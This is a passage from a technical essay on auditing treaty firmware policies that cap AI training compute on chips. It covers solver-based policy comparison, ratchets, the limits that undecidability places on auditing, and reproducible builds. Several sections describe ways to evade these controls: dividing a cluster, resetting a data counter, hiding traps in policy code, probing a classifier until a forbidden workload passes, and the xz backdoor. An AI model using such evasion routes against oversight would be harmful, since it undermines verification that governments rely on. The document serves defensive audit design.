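At about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second each, 512 of Nvidia's later B200 chips would need 2.75 years at full speed to reach the cap, and training usually runs well below full speed. Hardly anyone would spend that long on a single run, so the exemption seems harmless for B200s. But the newest chips have advertised speeds above $10^{16}$ in very low-precision arithmetic, and 512 chips sustaining $10^{16}$ would reach the cap in about seven and a half months. Whether the exemption has any effect within a treaty's lifetime could therefore depend on how the policy counts low-precision operations.

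The calculation also assumes that the small cluster did all the work. Suppose instead that a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips at $10^{15}$ operations a second each. Training reaches $10^{26}$ operations in less than twelve days and stops, as both versions require. The developer then moves the model to 512 chips. If the tally carries over with the model, as it must for the cap to be of much use, version 1 blocks further training and version 2 allows it. The small cluster can then add about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations a year, enough for a good deal more training.

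The definition of "cluster" could leave a bigger gap. If a cluster means the chips on one internal network, an owner could divide 100,000 chips into 196 networks of at most 512, connect them with slower links, and continue the original run without a licence. The solver can't detect this, because the formula takes the number of chips in a cluster as given.

Reviewers can add some of these physical facts to the query. If $n$ chips run for $d$ seconds at a speed of at most $s$, reviewers can add the condition $T \le n \times s \times d$ and ask for a newly allowed case within one year. At the B200's speed, 512 chips can do at most $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations in that time, so the answer is "unsatisfiable". That result would be correct under the added condition, but it would be a bad reason to sign because the condition excludes both the imported model and the divided cluster. A party that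 adds assumptions to a query should therefore send them to the other parties along with the result.

The six newly refused combinations need the same scrutiny. Their number doesn't show how often clocks lose synchronisation. An owner with a reliable time source might never trigger the rule, while one that keeps its chips off the internet might trigger it every month. Aarne and Petrie worry that whoever holds a controlling share of votes could pass rules that throttle a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. A clock rule could have that effect without naming any state, if most of the isolated data centres were in one country. The solver would list the refused cases, but a person who knows where the data centres are would have to notice the pattern.

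### Margrave, Zelkova and Cedar

The table method quickly becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) studies a real program whose policy had 50 pairs of an attribute and a value, such as "role is faculty". If each pair is a yes-or-no condition, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, and checking a billion of them a second would take 13 days. A security specialist at a large American financial institution told the researchers that typical policies there had 5 to 20 pairs, with a practical upper limit of about 100. Checking every combination of 100 pairs would take far too long.

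The tool Margrave converts each XACML policy into a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order that ends in "permit", "deny" or "not applicable". Margrave merges identical parts of the flowchart and drops questions that make no difference. This usually keeps the flowchart small, but in the worst case its size doubles with each added condition. To compare two policies, Margrave goes through both flowcharts together and records where their results differ.

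The main example is a university's rules on grades. Faculty can assign both internal and external grades, and students can receive external ones. A careless administrator adds teaching assistants by giving them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight newly permitted requests, four of them about external grades. Adding assistants shouldn't have affected external grades, so an attentive administrator would find the mistake without writing a formal requirement. On a 1.5 GHz desktop computer, reading in a policy took at most 355 milliseconds, and the comparison took negligible time.

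This version of Margrave supported only part of XACML and excluded complex conditions, so another program would have had to turn "above $10^{26}$" into a yes or a no before Margrave could handle the worked policy. Later versions use a query language. An example in Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis* searches for disagreements in either direction between two policies for reviewing conference papers. Margrave returns a scenario in which someone who is both an author and a reviewer is assigned to a paper with which they have a conflict of interest. It also determines that checking scenarios with three objects (here a person, an action and a paper) is enough, so finding no disagreement among them would have meant that the policies had none.

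Amazon's Zelkova applies SMT solvers to the company's cloud policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. According to *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*, Zelkova translates a policy into formulas about text, text patterns, whole numbers and fixed-length strings of bits, and passes them to several solvers, including Z3 and CVC4. Backes and colleagues classify the problem as PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on every input. Amazon uses the tool commercially despite this, because the policies people write are seldom the worst cases.

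Cedar's designers took the opposite approach and restricted the language so that every policy translates exactly into a form that a solver can, in principle, always decide. Cutler and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a to-do list application. One rule lets any user create lists and view their own, and another forbids interns to create lists. Someone merges the two into a single rule, and the solver returns an example in which an intern called Aaron can no longer view his lists. Adding one condition to the merged rule fixes it.

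Cutler and colleagues also timed the comparison on three sets of rules, each short enough to print in the paper's appendix. They rewrote each set twice, once in an equivalent form and once with a subtle error. Translating and solving together took 45 to 120 milliseconds for the correct rewrites and 55 to 134 milliseconds for the wrong ones. When they wrote the paper, they had proved by hand that the translation is exact and were still working on a machine-checked proof. The translation treats whole numbers as 64-bit values, as Cedar does, so a counterexample can reveal an overflow that a reader thinking in ordinary arithmetic would miss.

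A chip policy like the worked example is smaller than any of these, so computing time shouldn't be an obstacle to comparing versions. Reviewers will spend much longer deciding how to define "cluster" and "synchronised" than running the solver.

### Counting and describing the differences

A solver can show that versions 1 and 2 each allow something the other refuses, so neither is stricter overall, but not how much each one allows. At a software engineering conference in 2022, William Eiers and colleagues introduced a way to measure how permissive a policy is by counting the requests it allows. According to Vatsa and colleagues, the method builds an automaton, a kind of flowchart for text, that accepts exactly the allowed requests, then counts the paths through it. Text can be any length, so the user has to set a maximum for the count to be finite.

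Vatsa and colleagues used this method to compare 546 pairs of AWS policies, each made up of an original and an altered copy. The copy was more permissive in 302 pairs, less permissive in 48 and equivalent in 126. In another 44 pairs, each policy allowed something that the other refused, as with the two versions of the worked policy. The comparison timed out for the remaining 26 pairs (4.8%). In a separate test on single policies, solving and counting averaged about 5.8 seconds per AWS policy on a 16-core workstation with 256 gigabytes of memory.

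For the example policy, the number of allowed combinations falls from 12 to 7. That figure should probably not go to negotiators on its own, because it suggests that the policy only became stricter, when the change that matters most to a rival government may be the one newly allowed case. It also gives every combination equal weight, including some that may never happen. Counting individual tally values instead of combinations would be worse, because almost all possible values could lie in a range that no real workload will reach.

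The same tool, PolicySummarizer, also tries to describe the difference in readable form. An exact description taken from the automaton can be unreadable. One rule about two folders of music files produced a pattern of more than 4,000 characters. A language model therefore shortens the pattern, and the tool counts how many requests both the short and exact versions match. If the overlap falls below a threshold set by the user, the tool shows the exact version instead.

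In tests on newly allowed requests, the short description was exact in 298 of 340 cases and had essentially nothing in common with the truth in 25. These results are the best of five attempts with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and a current model would probably do better. The check is still needed because a reader can't tell a wrong description from a right one by looking at it. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 for high-assurance reviews, so the tool shows a short description only if it matches exactly up to the chosen length.

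The study also tested whether language models could do the job without the formal methods. Its reasoning models correctly predicted between 59% and 68% of decisions on sample requests, compared with 50% for guessing. Those models are now old too, but the covering note on version 2 shows why a fluent summary, whoever wrote it, should come with the results of the two queries.

### Standing checks

A comparison finds what changed and leaves people to decide whether they mind. A standing check states in advance something that every version must satisfy. For example, chip owners may want a guarantee that no policy will ever refuse a workload below some size $X$. To test a new version $V$, a reviewer asks the solver for a case of

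$$V \land T < X$$

and hopes that the answer is "unsatisfiable". Version 1 passes for any $X$ up to $10^{26}$. Version 2 fails for every positive $X$, and the counterexample is a small workload on a chip with an unsynchronised clock. The check would have exposed the clock sentence even to an owner who had never seen version 1.

A government worried about large training runs might instead want to check that no policy allows an unlicensed workload above $Y$. It would search for a case where $\lnot V \land T > Y \land \lnot L$ holds. Version 2 fails this check too, because it exempts small clusters from the cap. A party can keep a library of such checks and run them all on each new draft.

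Amazon already does something similar on a large scale with Block Public Access, a feature built on Zelkova that stops customers from accidentally opening their stored files to the whole world. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains how the check defines "public". Amazon extracts the accounts, networks and users that a policy names as trusted, and treats the policy as public if it grants access to anyone outside that small set. Internet addresses complicate this, because a policy can wrongly look public if each address counts as a separate trusted party. A check on "workloads below $X$" would need similar care over what counts as one workload.

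Checks catch only violations of the requirements someone wrote down. Fisler and colleagues note that these lists are rarely complete, so they also offer change analysis. Checks can still expose an overlooked combination of circumstances. In their grading example, the requirement that nobody may both assign and receive external grades failed when the university let relatives of faculty take courses, because a professor's spouse may also be a professor. They fixed this by adding a constraint in Margrave that no one holds both roles. The same fix in a chip policy would be safe only if something other than the policy guaranteed that the excluded case couldn't happen.

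### Ratchets and other rules about future rules

Standing checks that reviewers run before signing protect only parties who can block a policy by refusing to sign. Chip owners and small states would be safer if the chip itself rejected any update that failed a check, as in Dalrymple's original concept. Aarne and Petrie describe such checks as rules about future rules. They think these rules could make k-of-n approval more acceptable to states without a veto, but doubt that anyone could precisely write the most useful ones, such as a rule that future policies must not advantage or disadvantage particular states. A solver can check a statement about tallies and licences, but there is no agreed way to express "disadvantage" as a formula.

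A baseline policy is the restrictive fallback that applies when a chip's current policy has expired. It offers simpler protection because it always allows small computations. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. An owner that objected to version 2's clock sentence could let version 1 expire and keep running small workloads, and no majority of approvers could stop it. Major states would probably still object to being excluded from frontier AI research indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie also expect the baseline to be technically very hard to build into early devices.

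They consider a ratchet relatively more feasible. Under a ratchet, rules can only become more permissive, so a new version must allow everything that the old one allowed. In the notation used above,

$$\lnot V_{\text{old}} \land V_{\text{new}} \text{ must be unsatisfiable.}$$

Version 2 fails the "newly refused" query because of the six combinations, and would pass without the clock sentence. The formula protects an owner only if the counting code stays the same, because code that counted twice would tighten the cap without changing the policy.

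A chip without a solver can still have a ratchet in practice. Aarne and Petrie point out that removing forced updates has much the same effect, because owners will install a new version only if it benefits them. The formal ratchet rejects a mixed change like version 2 for everyone. With voluntary updates, an owner of small clusters with reliable clocks would install it to gain the exemption, while an owner of large clusters would keep version 1.

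Either arrangement protects owners from a later policy that makes chips report to an authority or stop on command, but it also means nobody can force a new restriction on them. The treaty parties in the opening example couldn't lower their ceiling on chips with a ratchet, or add kinds of enforcement that the original firmware lacked. They would have to start with strict rules and loosen them as evidence came in. Aarne and Petrie imagine this happening after a major AI incident, when governments agree that the danger is real but not on how large it is. The first policy might ban everything above a moderate threshold, and later ones would add exceptions for types of workload known to be safe.

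Even this approach has a problem if the threshold becomes too high. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable systems with the same number of operations, so a computation below the original threshold may become dangerous. A ratchet would then prevent the parties from lowering the threshold. Aarne and Petrie add that older chips without guarantee hardware will cause the same problem anyway.

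The ratchet's most awkward consequence is that it can block security fixes. Suppose the first firmware has the missing-record error, so it skips the prohibition and lets unlicensed workloads exceed the cap. A repair makes the chip refuse workloads it used to allow. If the ratchet applies to what the chip does, it forbids the repair, even though the treaty has not changed. If the ratchet applies only to the written policy, it allows the repair, but when updates are voluntary, the owners who exploit the error are the least likely to install the new firmware. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this as a potentially significant downside.

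One proposal would pressure chip owners to update their firmware without forcing them to. Chips used for research could send advanced models only to chips that can attest to running suitably recent firmware. An owner who wanted those models would have to upgrade, but one who already had a model and an exploitable chip could keep the old firmware.

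## How a more expressive policy language makes audit harder

Comparing the worked policy with its replacement was easy because both consist of a few yes-or-no conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". Treaty parties will probably want rules that can't be written in this format, so drafters will ask for additions to the policy language. Each addition makes the language more expressive, meaning that more rules can be written in it. But it also makes some question slower for auditors to answer, or impossible to answer in general, and gives a dishonest drafter another place to hide something.

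### Parameter files and Boolean rules

The least expressive format is a parameter file, a list of values that a fixed program reads. It is enough to lower the ceiling from $10^{26}$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and an auditor can compare two such files by eye. The parties can also check the fixed program a single time, for all permitted values at once. If a solver proves that a licensed workload may run at any ceiling between $10^{25}$ and $10^{27}$, no later parameter file can change that. The proof should let all the parameters vary together, because their effects can combine. If one parameter sets the ceiling, another sets how many operations make up a unit, and each may vary by a factor of ten, together they can move the real ceiling by a factor of a hundred.

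A parameter file can't create an exemption that the program's authors didn't foresee. The parties need Boolean rules for that, such as the one that exempts clusters of up to 512 chips. A solver can still compare two policies made of such rules, usually quickly if they were written in good faith. But in the worst case the solver's work doubles with each added condition, so if someone has deliberately made a policy hard to analyse, the solver may take too long to be useful. Approvers can refuse to sign any policy that their tools can't analyse within, say, a day, so that the drafter has to simplify it.

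Boolean rules are also a poor way to express counts. Suppose a workload may exceed the ceiling if at least 50 of 100 inspectors have approved it. Written as a list of alternatives, the rule needs an entry for every possible group of 50 inspectors, or about $10^{29}$ entries.

### Arithmetic

With addition, the inspectors' rule fits on one line. Let $a_i$ be 1 if inspector $i$ has approved and 0 otherwise, and require $a_1 + \dots + a_{100} \ge 50$. Arithmetic also lets the parties give different weights to different operations. If an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, the ceiling becomes

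$$T_{16} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,T_8 > 10^{26}.$$

Both rules are linear, meaning they add quantities and multiply them only by constants. A solver can in principle settle any question about linear rules, even if the numbers have no upper limit, and it usually does so quickly for short policies.

Audit gets harder when a policy multiplies two measured quantities, such as the number of chips in a cluster and the hours it runs, to set a limit on chip-hours. Yuri Matiyasevich's work established in 1970 that no procedure can settle every question about rules with multiplication when the whole numbers involved can be any size. A chip's numbers have a fixed length, so the number of cases is finite, but a solver may still have no practical way to check them all. For example, a rule could allow any workload whose licence contains two numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to a certain 600-digit number.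 If the drafter made that number from two large primes, nobody else knows a practical way to find the pair. Reviewers would see the strange number in the policy, but they couldn't work out which licence it allows.

A hash function causes the same difficulty, and there are legitimate reasons to include one in a policy language. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow certain workloads once particular authorities have approved them, such as running a model that has passed its safety checks. A chip would most naturally recognise an approved model by its hash, so the policy would contain a list of 256-bit strings. If an update adds a string, a solver can show that the new version allows one more model, but it can't produce the model. The auditor needs a copy of the model or an assurance from someone who has examined it.

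### Memory across time

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Petrie and Aarne worry that a developer could bring the results of one training run into another under the label of outside data. They would let small amounts in without an explanation, as long as the chips log them so that they can't build up over time. Suppose a policy gives each cluster a lifetime allowance of one gigabyte, or $10^9$ bytes. It keeps a counter $D$, and when $d$ more bytes arrive it applies this rule:

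$$\text{if } D + d > 10^9, \text{ refuse; otherwise allow, and set } D \leftarrow D + d.$$

A draft replacement adds the sentence "D returns to zero when the owner installs a new licence." The two versions make the same decision for any given values of $D$ and $d$, so both queries from the semantic diff, "newly refused" and "newly allowed", are unsatisfiable. A reviewer who stopped there would conclude that nothing had changed. But an owner able to renew the licence once a minute could bring in a terabyte, enough for a very large model, in under 17 hours.

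To catch this, the auditor has to check sequences of events. One method is to write the rule out once for each event and give the solver the whole sequence. Three events are enough here: the cluster takes in a gigabyte, the owner renews the licence, and the cluster takes in one more byte. But even if the solver finds no fault in any sequence of 20 events, there might still be one that needs 21. A chip that checks once an hour makes 8,760 checks a year, and the formula gets longer with each one.

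A proof by induction covers sequences of every length. Let $A$ be the amount of data that has really come in since the start. The auditor chooses a statement, called an invariant, and uses the solver to confirm that it is true at the start and that no event can make it false. For the original policy, this invariant works:

$$D = A \;\land\; A \le 10^9.$$

Both quantities start at zero. Whenever the policy allows $d$ bytes, both grow by $d$ and stay within the limit. For the draft, the solver finds that a renewal breaks the invariant because it sets $D$ to zero and leaves $A$ unchanged.

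An auditor would more naturally begin with $A \le 10^9$, since the treaty limits $A$. That invariant alone fails even for the honest policy, because the solver returns a case where $A$ is already at the limit and $D$ is zero, so the policy allows the next byte. This case can never arise, but the invariant doesn't exclude it until someone thinks to add $D = A$. Tools can often guess the missing part for short programs, but no tool can do so for every program.

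### General code and Rice's theorem

Petrie and Aarne would eventually like chips to check whether a workload is performing gradient descent (the repeated adjustment of a model's weights that makes up most training), whether it is doing reinforcement learning, and whether a developer ran safety evaluations properly. A policy might detect gradient descent by looping through a log of operations and tracing how results feed back into the weights. If the loop can run at most 1,000 times, an analysis tool can write out all 1,000 rounds and treat the result as a long policy without loops. But workloads have no natural maximum length, so drafters will want loops that run until they reach the end of the log or meet some other condition.

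At that point, a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 limits what the auditor can check. Let $\varphi_p$ be the function that a program $p$ computes, and let $C$ be any set that contains some computable functions but not all of them. Rice proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program $p$ and always decide correctly whether $\varphi_p$ is in $C$. The standing check "never refuses a workload below $X$" describes such a set, and so does the comparison "allows nothing that the old policy refused". Both kinds of check worked on simpler policies.

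The reason is easiest to see with an example. Suppose someone claims to have a tool that can always determine whether a policy ever refuses a small workload. Take any computer program $M$ and write a policy that does the following:

1. It reads $t$, the number of cycles that the chip has counted so far.
2. It runs $M$ for $t$ steps.
3. It refuses the workload if $M$ has finished by then, and otherwise allows it.

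The policy always reaches a decision, and it refuses a small workload at some point if and only if $M$ eventually finishes. The tool could therefore determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem extends the result to every other property of a program's behaviour, except those that all programs have or all lack.

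The theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, and they often do. It doesn't apply to restricted languages in which nobody can write the troublesome policy above. A tool can also reject every policy it can't prove safe, though it will then reject some harmless ones. Because the theorem concerns behaviour, a tool can still check whether a policy's text contains an instruction to send data over the network.

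The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a real guarantee processor, because the processor has finite memory. A tool could in principle follow a policy through every state of that memory, but one megabyte has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ states, a number with 2.4 million digits. Designers could force every policy to stop after a million steps so that the chip always gets a decision, but an auditor would still have far too many possible inputs to check.

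### Why testing doesn't fill the gap

When no tool can analyse a policy, the obvious fallback is to run it on a great many inputs. That is unlikely to expose a trap like the secret 64-bit licence number that could slip past Cedar's nightly tests. Even at a billion tests a second, trying all $2^{64}$ values takes

$$\frac{2^{64}}{10^9} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{10} \text{ seconds} \approx 585 \text{ years}.$$

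A government with a million such test machines could try every 64-bit value in about five hours, so it would find a trap that depends on only one. The drafter can counter this by making the trap depend on both a licence number and a 64-bit workload identifier, which gives $2^{128}$ cases. The same machines would need about $10^{16}$ years to test them all. A policy that remembers earlier events is even harder to test, because the trap could require a particular sequence of inputs.

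If the policy compares the licence number directly with a constant, a solver or an attentive reader can find the constant quickly. But in a general-purpose language, a drafter can spread the condition over many lines that each look reasonable.

### Learned classifiers

Some rules can't be worded exactly. For example, nobody has a formula for whether a workload looks like reinforcement learning disguised as something else. Petrie and Aarne suggest that software could learn to recognise suspicious patterns from examples of compliant and forbidden workloads. They also suggest running a large language model next to the chip to check usage statistics and the logs of kernels, the small programs that an AI chip executes, for attempts to disguise a workload. Running the model locally would give the developer credible evidence that no information about its work leaves the building.

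A policy that uses a language model as a classifier is the hardest format to audit. An update to the model replaces billions of numbers, none of which means anything alone. A solver can prove narrow facts about small neural networks, but even a network with 1,000 simple on-off units has up to $2^{1000}$ patterns of activity. More computing power wouldn't fully solve the problem, because proving that the classifier catches reinforcement learning requires an exact definition of reinforcement learning. If the parties had one, they could have put it in the policy.

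Approvers are left with statistical testing. Suppose they test a classifier on 10,000 compliant workloads and it stops none of them. They can then say with 95% confidence that it wrongly stops fewer than about 3 in 10,000. In a data centre that starts 50,000 workloads a day, that could still mean up to 15 wrongful refusals a day. The estimate also depends on future workloads resembling the tested ones, which is a reasonable assumption for honest developers but a bad one for anyone trying to get past the classifier. Petrie and Aarne point out that an adversary who doesn't mind being caught could keep altering a forbidden workload until the classifier lets it through.

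Their best defence against this is to keep the details of the classifier secret. An adversary would then have to guess what would pass, and a later version of the classifier, applied to old logs, might still expose the attempt. But a treaty party can't audit a classifier it isn't allowed to see. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that secrecy would be hard to maintain against states, and impossible in agreements that rely on openness. A Boolean rule mostly avoids this conflict, since knowing that the ceiling is $10^{26}$ doesn't help anyone exceed it.

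A classifier would do less damage if its result only triggered a human inspection. The developer would then have to explain a false alarm. Petrie and Aarne propose a method that might help, in which the developer reproduces the false alarm on a different, harmless workload and so keeps the real one private.

### What the flexHEG reports ask for

The flexHEG reports set goals for both expressiveness and auditability. Petrie and Aarne's list of 25 design goals begins with the ability to execute general-purpose logic, so that the hardware can support guarantees nobody has thought of yet. The list also requires that outsiders can verify the system and that it contains no back door for surveillance or control. They want their planned language for describing workloads to be flexible, "but not so flexible that analysis of these logs is intractable". To enforce the most ambitious kind of policy entirely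 by itself, a chip would have to judge whether any arbitrary computation is dangerous. Aarne and Petrie think this "may not be entirely feasible", partly because misuse often depends on what people do with a result, which the chip can't see.

These goals conflict less than they seem to. A processor that can run any program can run an interpreter for a very limited language, and the approvers could agree to write nearly all their policies in that language. The hardware would still be general-purpose, but they would use that generality only for rare, heavily reviewed changes to the interpreter. The reports don't propose separating policies from the interpreter in this way, and in Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme a rule change is a firmware update.

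Petrie and Aarne also mention Rice's theorem, and call its relevance to AI workloads unclear. They are concerned with a chip that has to judge a developer's program. If the chip logs each operation as it happens, it avoids the problem, because the log is a list of what the program did, with no branches or loops. This works well for workloads, but it doesn't help a treaty party judge a policy, because the party has to decide before the policy runs, and for every possible workload.

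If each chip runs about ten kernels a second and each kernel takes a kilobyte to describe, a cluster of 100,000 chips adds a gigabyte to the log every second. No single device could store the whole log for long, so the guarantee processors would have to share the checking. The policy then becomes a program that runs in many places at once and has to handle failed devices and late messages, which makes it considerably harder to audit than a program on one chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the description language and the system that checks its accuracy would take around 20 person-years, basic guarantees such as counting operations at least 4, and exploring sophisticated guarantees 10 or more.

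The chip could require a complete description of each workload in advance and accept only descriptions without branches. These descriptions would be much easier to analyze, but they could not represent mixture-of-experts models, in which the data determine which parts of the network run. A treaty that required this format would in effect ban those models because its description language was too simple to express them.

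### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar, the language AWS built for access control, shows what designers have to give up to get exact answers from a solver. Its policies can't change stored data, so they couldn't maintain the one-gigabyte counter, and they have no general loops. In the version Cutler and colleagues describe, a policy can multiply a number only by a constant, so it can't express the limit on chip-hours. It can match text only with a simple wildcard, and it can search only by testing whether something belongs to a set or a group.

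Cedar's developers have turned down additions that would break the analysis. *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) would have let a policy test whether a condition holds for every member of a set, or for at least one. A chip policy could use `all?` to require that every chip in a cluster has passed inspection. The developers accepted the proposal in November 2023 and revised it to make it easier to analyse. They rejected it in May 2024 because they found that even the revised version could not be analysed without further restrictions.

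Cutler and colleagues describe a similar problem elsewhere in Cedar. If the translator adds a condition about all teams in the data, such as "no team is a member of itself", the solver's problem becomes undecidable, and in practice the solver times out or returns "unknown". Cedar avoids this by adding conditions only about the users and groups that a policy mentions, because their number stays the same however much data the application stores. A rule about every chip in a cluster applies to a number of chips that isn't fixed in this way.

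The guarantee from Cutler and colleagues' exact translation covers only policies that have passed Cedar's validator, but a policy can run without validation, according to Cedar's documentation. On a governed chip, a drafter could therefore write a policy outside the analysable part of the language. A treaty would need to close this gap, so the chip should reject any policy that fails validation.

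Rego, a popular policy language based on the database language Datalog, allows recursive rules, in which a definition refers to itself. A drafter could use one to say that two chips are linked if they connect directly or through any number of other chips. But no algorithm can decide for all Datalog programs whether two of them are equivalent, so no tool can guarantee a semantic diff, which compares what two policies do. Cedar also reached decisions 43 to 81 times faster than Rego in Cutler and colleagues' tests on three sample applications. Cedar's developers ran those tests, though they published the code and data.

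Sentinel, a policy language from HashiCorp, has both tests that Cedar rejected, along with functions and imports. Its designers wanted it to be easy for non-programmers to learn. A diplomat might well find a Sentinel policy easier to read than a Cedar policy that works around the missing features, but be less likely to get an exact answer about the Sentinel policy from a tool.

### How well people find hidden faults

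If the tools can't analyze a policy, people have to read the code. The experiment in the previous section is discouraging, since fewer than half of the 41 graduate students and software engineers noticed that two short access policies were equivalent. Those policies had no loops, and nobody was trying to deceive the readers.

Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write a program in the language C that looks innocent but secretly does something harmful. The organiser, Scott Craver of Binghamton University, designed the 2015 task with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. *Faking Fissile Material*, by the winner, Linus Åkesson, explains that the program was supposed to detect fissile material so that one country could verify that another was destroying real warheads. Entrants had to hide a weakness that would let the second country trigger false positives and destroy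 only fakes. The program had to be able to pass a code review, and the weakness had to look like an ordinary bug if anyone found it.

NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* describes the program's task as a simple data-processing problem. Craver received more than 40 submissions and wrote in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016) that all were "of high quality", which left him with a long list of runners-up.

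The judges knew that every entry contained a fault and judged how well it was hidden, so the contest didn't measure how often reviewers miss such faults. But an unpaid hobby contest attracted dozens of good entries for a small program, which suggests that the skill of hiding them isn't rare. Treaty reviewers would have a harder job than the judges because they would have more code to read and wouldn't know whether it contained a fault.

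The requirement that the weakness look like a bug may matter most for a treaty. A government that finds such a weakness in a rival's draft can have it removed but can't easily prove bad faith. The rival can apologise and fix the line, so it loses very little by trying to insert one.

### Asking the author for a proof

Rice's theorem concerns an auditor who receives only a program. A policy's author knows why it is supposed to work and could be required to supply a proof with it. Finding a proof can take months, but a fairly small program can check one mechanically. For the one-gigabyte allowance, if the author supplies the invariant $D = A \land A \le 10^9$, the auditor doesn't have to find it, and the solver can complete the proof. A dishonest author gains nothing by supplying a false invariant because the check fails.

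This is the most convincing of the replies, and it shifts the work to the people who want the new policy. Its weak point is that the author may prove the wrong property. A drafter who wanted to hide the licence reset could offer a valid proof that $D$ never exceeds $10^9$, which is true of the draft but has no bearing on how much data really comes in. The recipients should therefore write down the properties they want before they see the draft, and they have to define quantities like $A$ themselves.

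Proofs also take a lot of work. AWS needed more than three lines of proof for each line of its Cedar model, even though Cedar was designed to be simple. A harmless policy may still be hard to prove harmless, so an urgent security fix could miss its deadline while its developers look for a proof. Properties that nobody can define, such as fairness between states, cannot be proved at all.

### AI reviewers on both sides

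AI systems make much of this easier. For example, an AI system rewrote a compression library in Lean, which Pant described in 2026, and the only bugs testers found were in code the proofs didn't cover. The AI's authorship didn't matter because Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it.

If a language model flags a policy as allowing an unlicensed run above the ceiling, a reviewer can ask for the exact input and run the policy on it, as with a solver's counterexample. A model's review that finds no faults in the code is much weaker evidence. A treaty party would have particular reason to doubt such a review if a company in the drafter's country built the model.

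More reviewers help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each AI review has a 30% chance of spotting a certain planted fault. (The figure is invented.) Ten independent reviews would find it with a probability of

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

Ten runs of the same model aren't independent, however. If the fault exploits something the model consistently overlooks, the tenth run will probably miss it too. A drafter with access to the reviewers' model can also test versions of the policy in private and send out only one that passes. Petrie and Aarne expect an adversary to do the same against a known workload classifier. Parties could reduce this risk by keeping some of their review tools secret, which is easier than keeping a classifier secret when it has to run on everyone's chips.

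Cheaper AI review probably makes auditors much more likely to catch honest mistakes. It probably also helps them catch sabotage, but how much is hard to estimate. The gain is most reliable where the AI produces something that a simple program can check, which is easier to arrange when the policy language has an exact meaning and few features.

### Where the complexity goes

The least expressive policy language isn't always the easiest to audit, because its restrictions can make policies longer. If a policy can't contain a loop, drafters may write out every round by hand. In the extreme case of the inspectors' rule, which has $10^{29}$ alternatives, one extra feature turns a policy that would be impossible to write out into a line that anybody can read. Supporting linear arithmetic adds little to the solver's work and can make policies much shorter.

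Drafters can also move the difficult part into a built-in function or into the software around the policy. Cutler and colleagues describe this happening with Rego. It has no built-in notion of indirect membership in a group, so some users may prefer to compute all the memberships beforehand. That makes decisions faster, but it takes a substantial part of the access rules out of the policy, where an auditor of the policy won't see it. Cedar has a mechanism for adding new data types with their own functions, and its IP addresses and decimal numbers both came in that way. In a chip policy, the end of this road would be

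$$\text{refuse} \iff \text{isDangerous}(\text{workload}).$$

A solver can analyse this policy instantly and prove that two versions are equivalent as long as isDangerous stays the same, but this analysis does not show anything about which workloads the chip will stop.

Moving complexity into a built-in function still has an advantage if the function rarely changes. The code that tallies operations is complicated, but the parties could spend a year reviewing it, record its hash, and then use it in dozens of policies. If an update changed the function, its hash would change too, and the parties would have to repeat the review. With general code, any update could change everything, so in principle every update would need a review that long. The advantage disappears if drafters send a new built-in function with each policy, or if the function contains a classifier that needs regular retraining.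 If policies expire after one or three months, a year-long review is possible only for parts that stay the same through many updates.

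## Rebuilding the signed binary from the published source

Reviewers compare policies and prove properties of them in source form, but the chip runs a binary, and the approvers sign only the binary's hash. Even a perfect review of the source gives no assurance about what the chip does until someone shows that the binary was built from that source.

A reproducible build yields the same binary, bit for bit, for anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools. A chip owner who compiles the published source and gets a file whose hash matches the signed one knows that the signed binary corresponds to that source, without trusting the machine that built the original. Levsen (2026) cautions in *Reproducing Debian in the real world* that a reproducible build does not make insecure software secure.

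### The xz backdoor

The parties first have to agree on which files count as the source. In March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, while investigating why remote logins to a test machine had become about half a second slower. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending more than two years earning the project's trust. The malicious machine code was in the project's public repository, disguised as test files, and did nothing by itself. The script that inserted it during compilation was only in the release archives, the packages of source code that Linux distributions download and build from, so a reviewer who read every script in the repository would not have found that script.

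Reproducible builds alone wouldn't have exposed the attack. Two distributions that compiled the same release archive with the same tools could have got identical binaries, both with the backdoor. A build from the repository would have differed, but release archives often contain extra files for innocent reasons, so the difference might not have alarmed anyone. In May 2024, the Reproducible Builds project described an index of source archives set up in response to the backdoor (Reproducible Builds, 2024). The index showed that several Linux distributions used the same source for zsh 5.9, a command-line program, but that this source didn't match zsh's own repository.

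Tracing a release back to its repository can take a lot of work. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a test in which researchers looked for the exact saved version, or commit, behind releases of 2,984 Python packages. Version labels seemed to work for 85% of the packages. For the rest, auditors would have had to search more than 10.3 million commits, but a tool that matched the files' contents cut this to under 65,000.

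Treaty parties can avoid the problem by having reviewers and builders work from the same archive, identified by an agreed hash. The archive should hold everything the build reads, including scripts and test data, and the drafter should have to explain any file that isn't human-readable.

### Building on separate machines

With the archive settled, the parties could proceed as follows.

1. They fix the inputs: the hashes of the source archive, the compiler, the libraries and every other build tool, along with the exact commands and settings.
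2. Each party obtains these files, checks their hashes, and puts them on a machine that it controls. It disconnects the machine from the network so that the build can't fetch anything else.
3. Each party compiles the source and computes the SHA-256 hash of the result.
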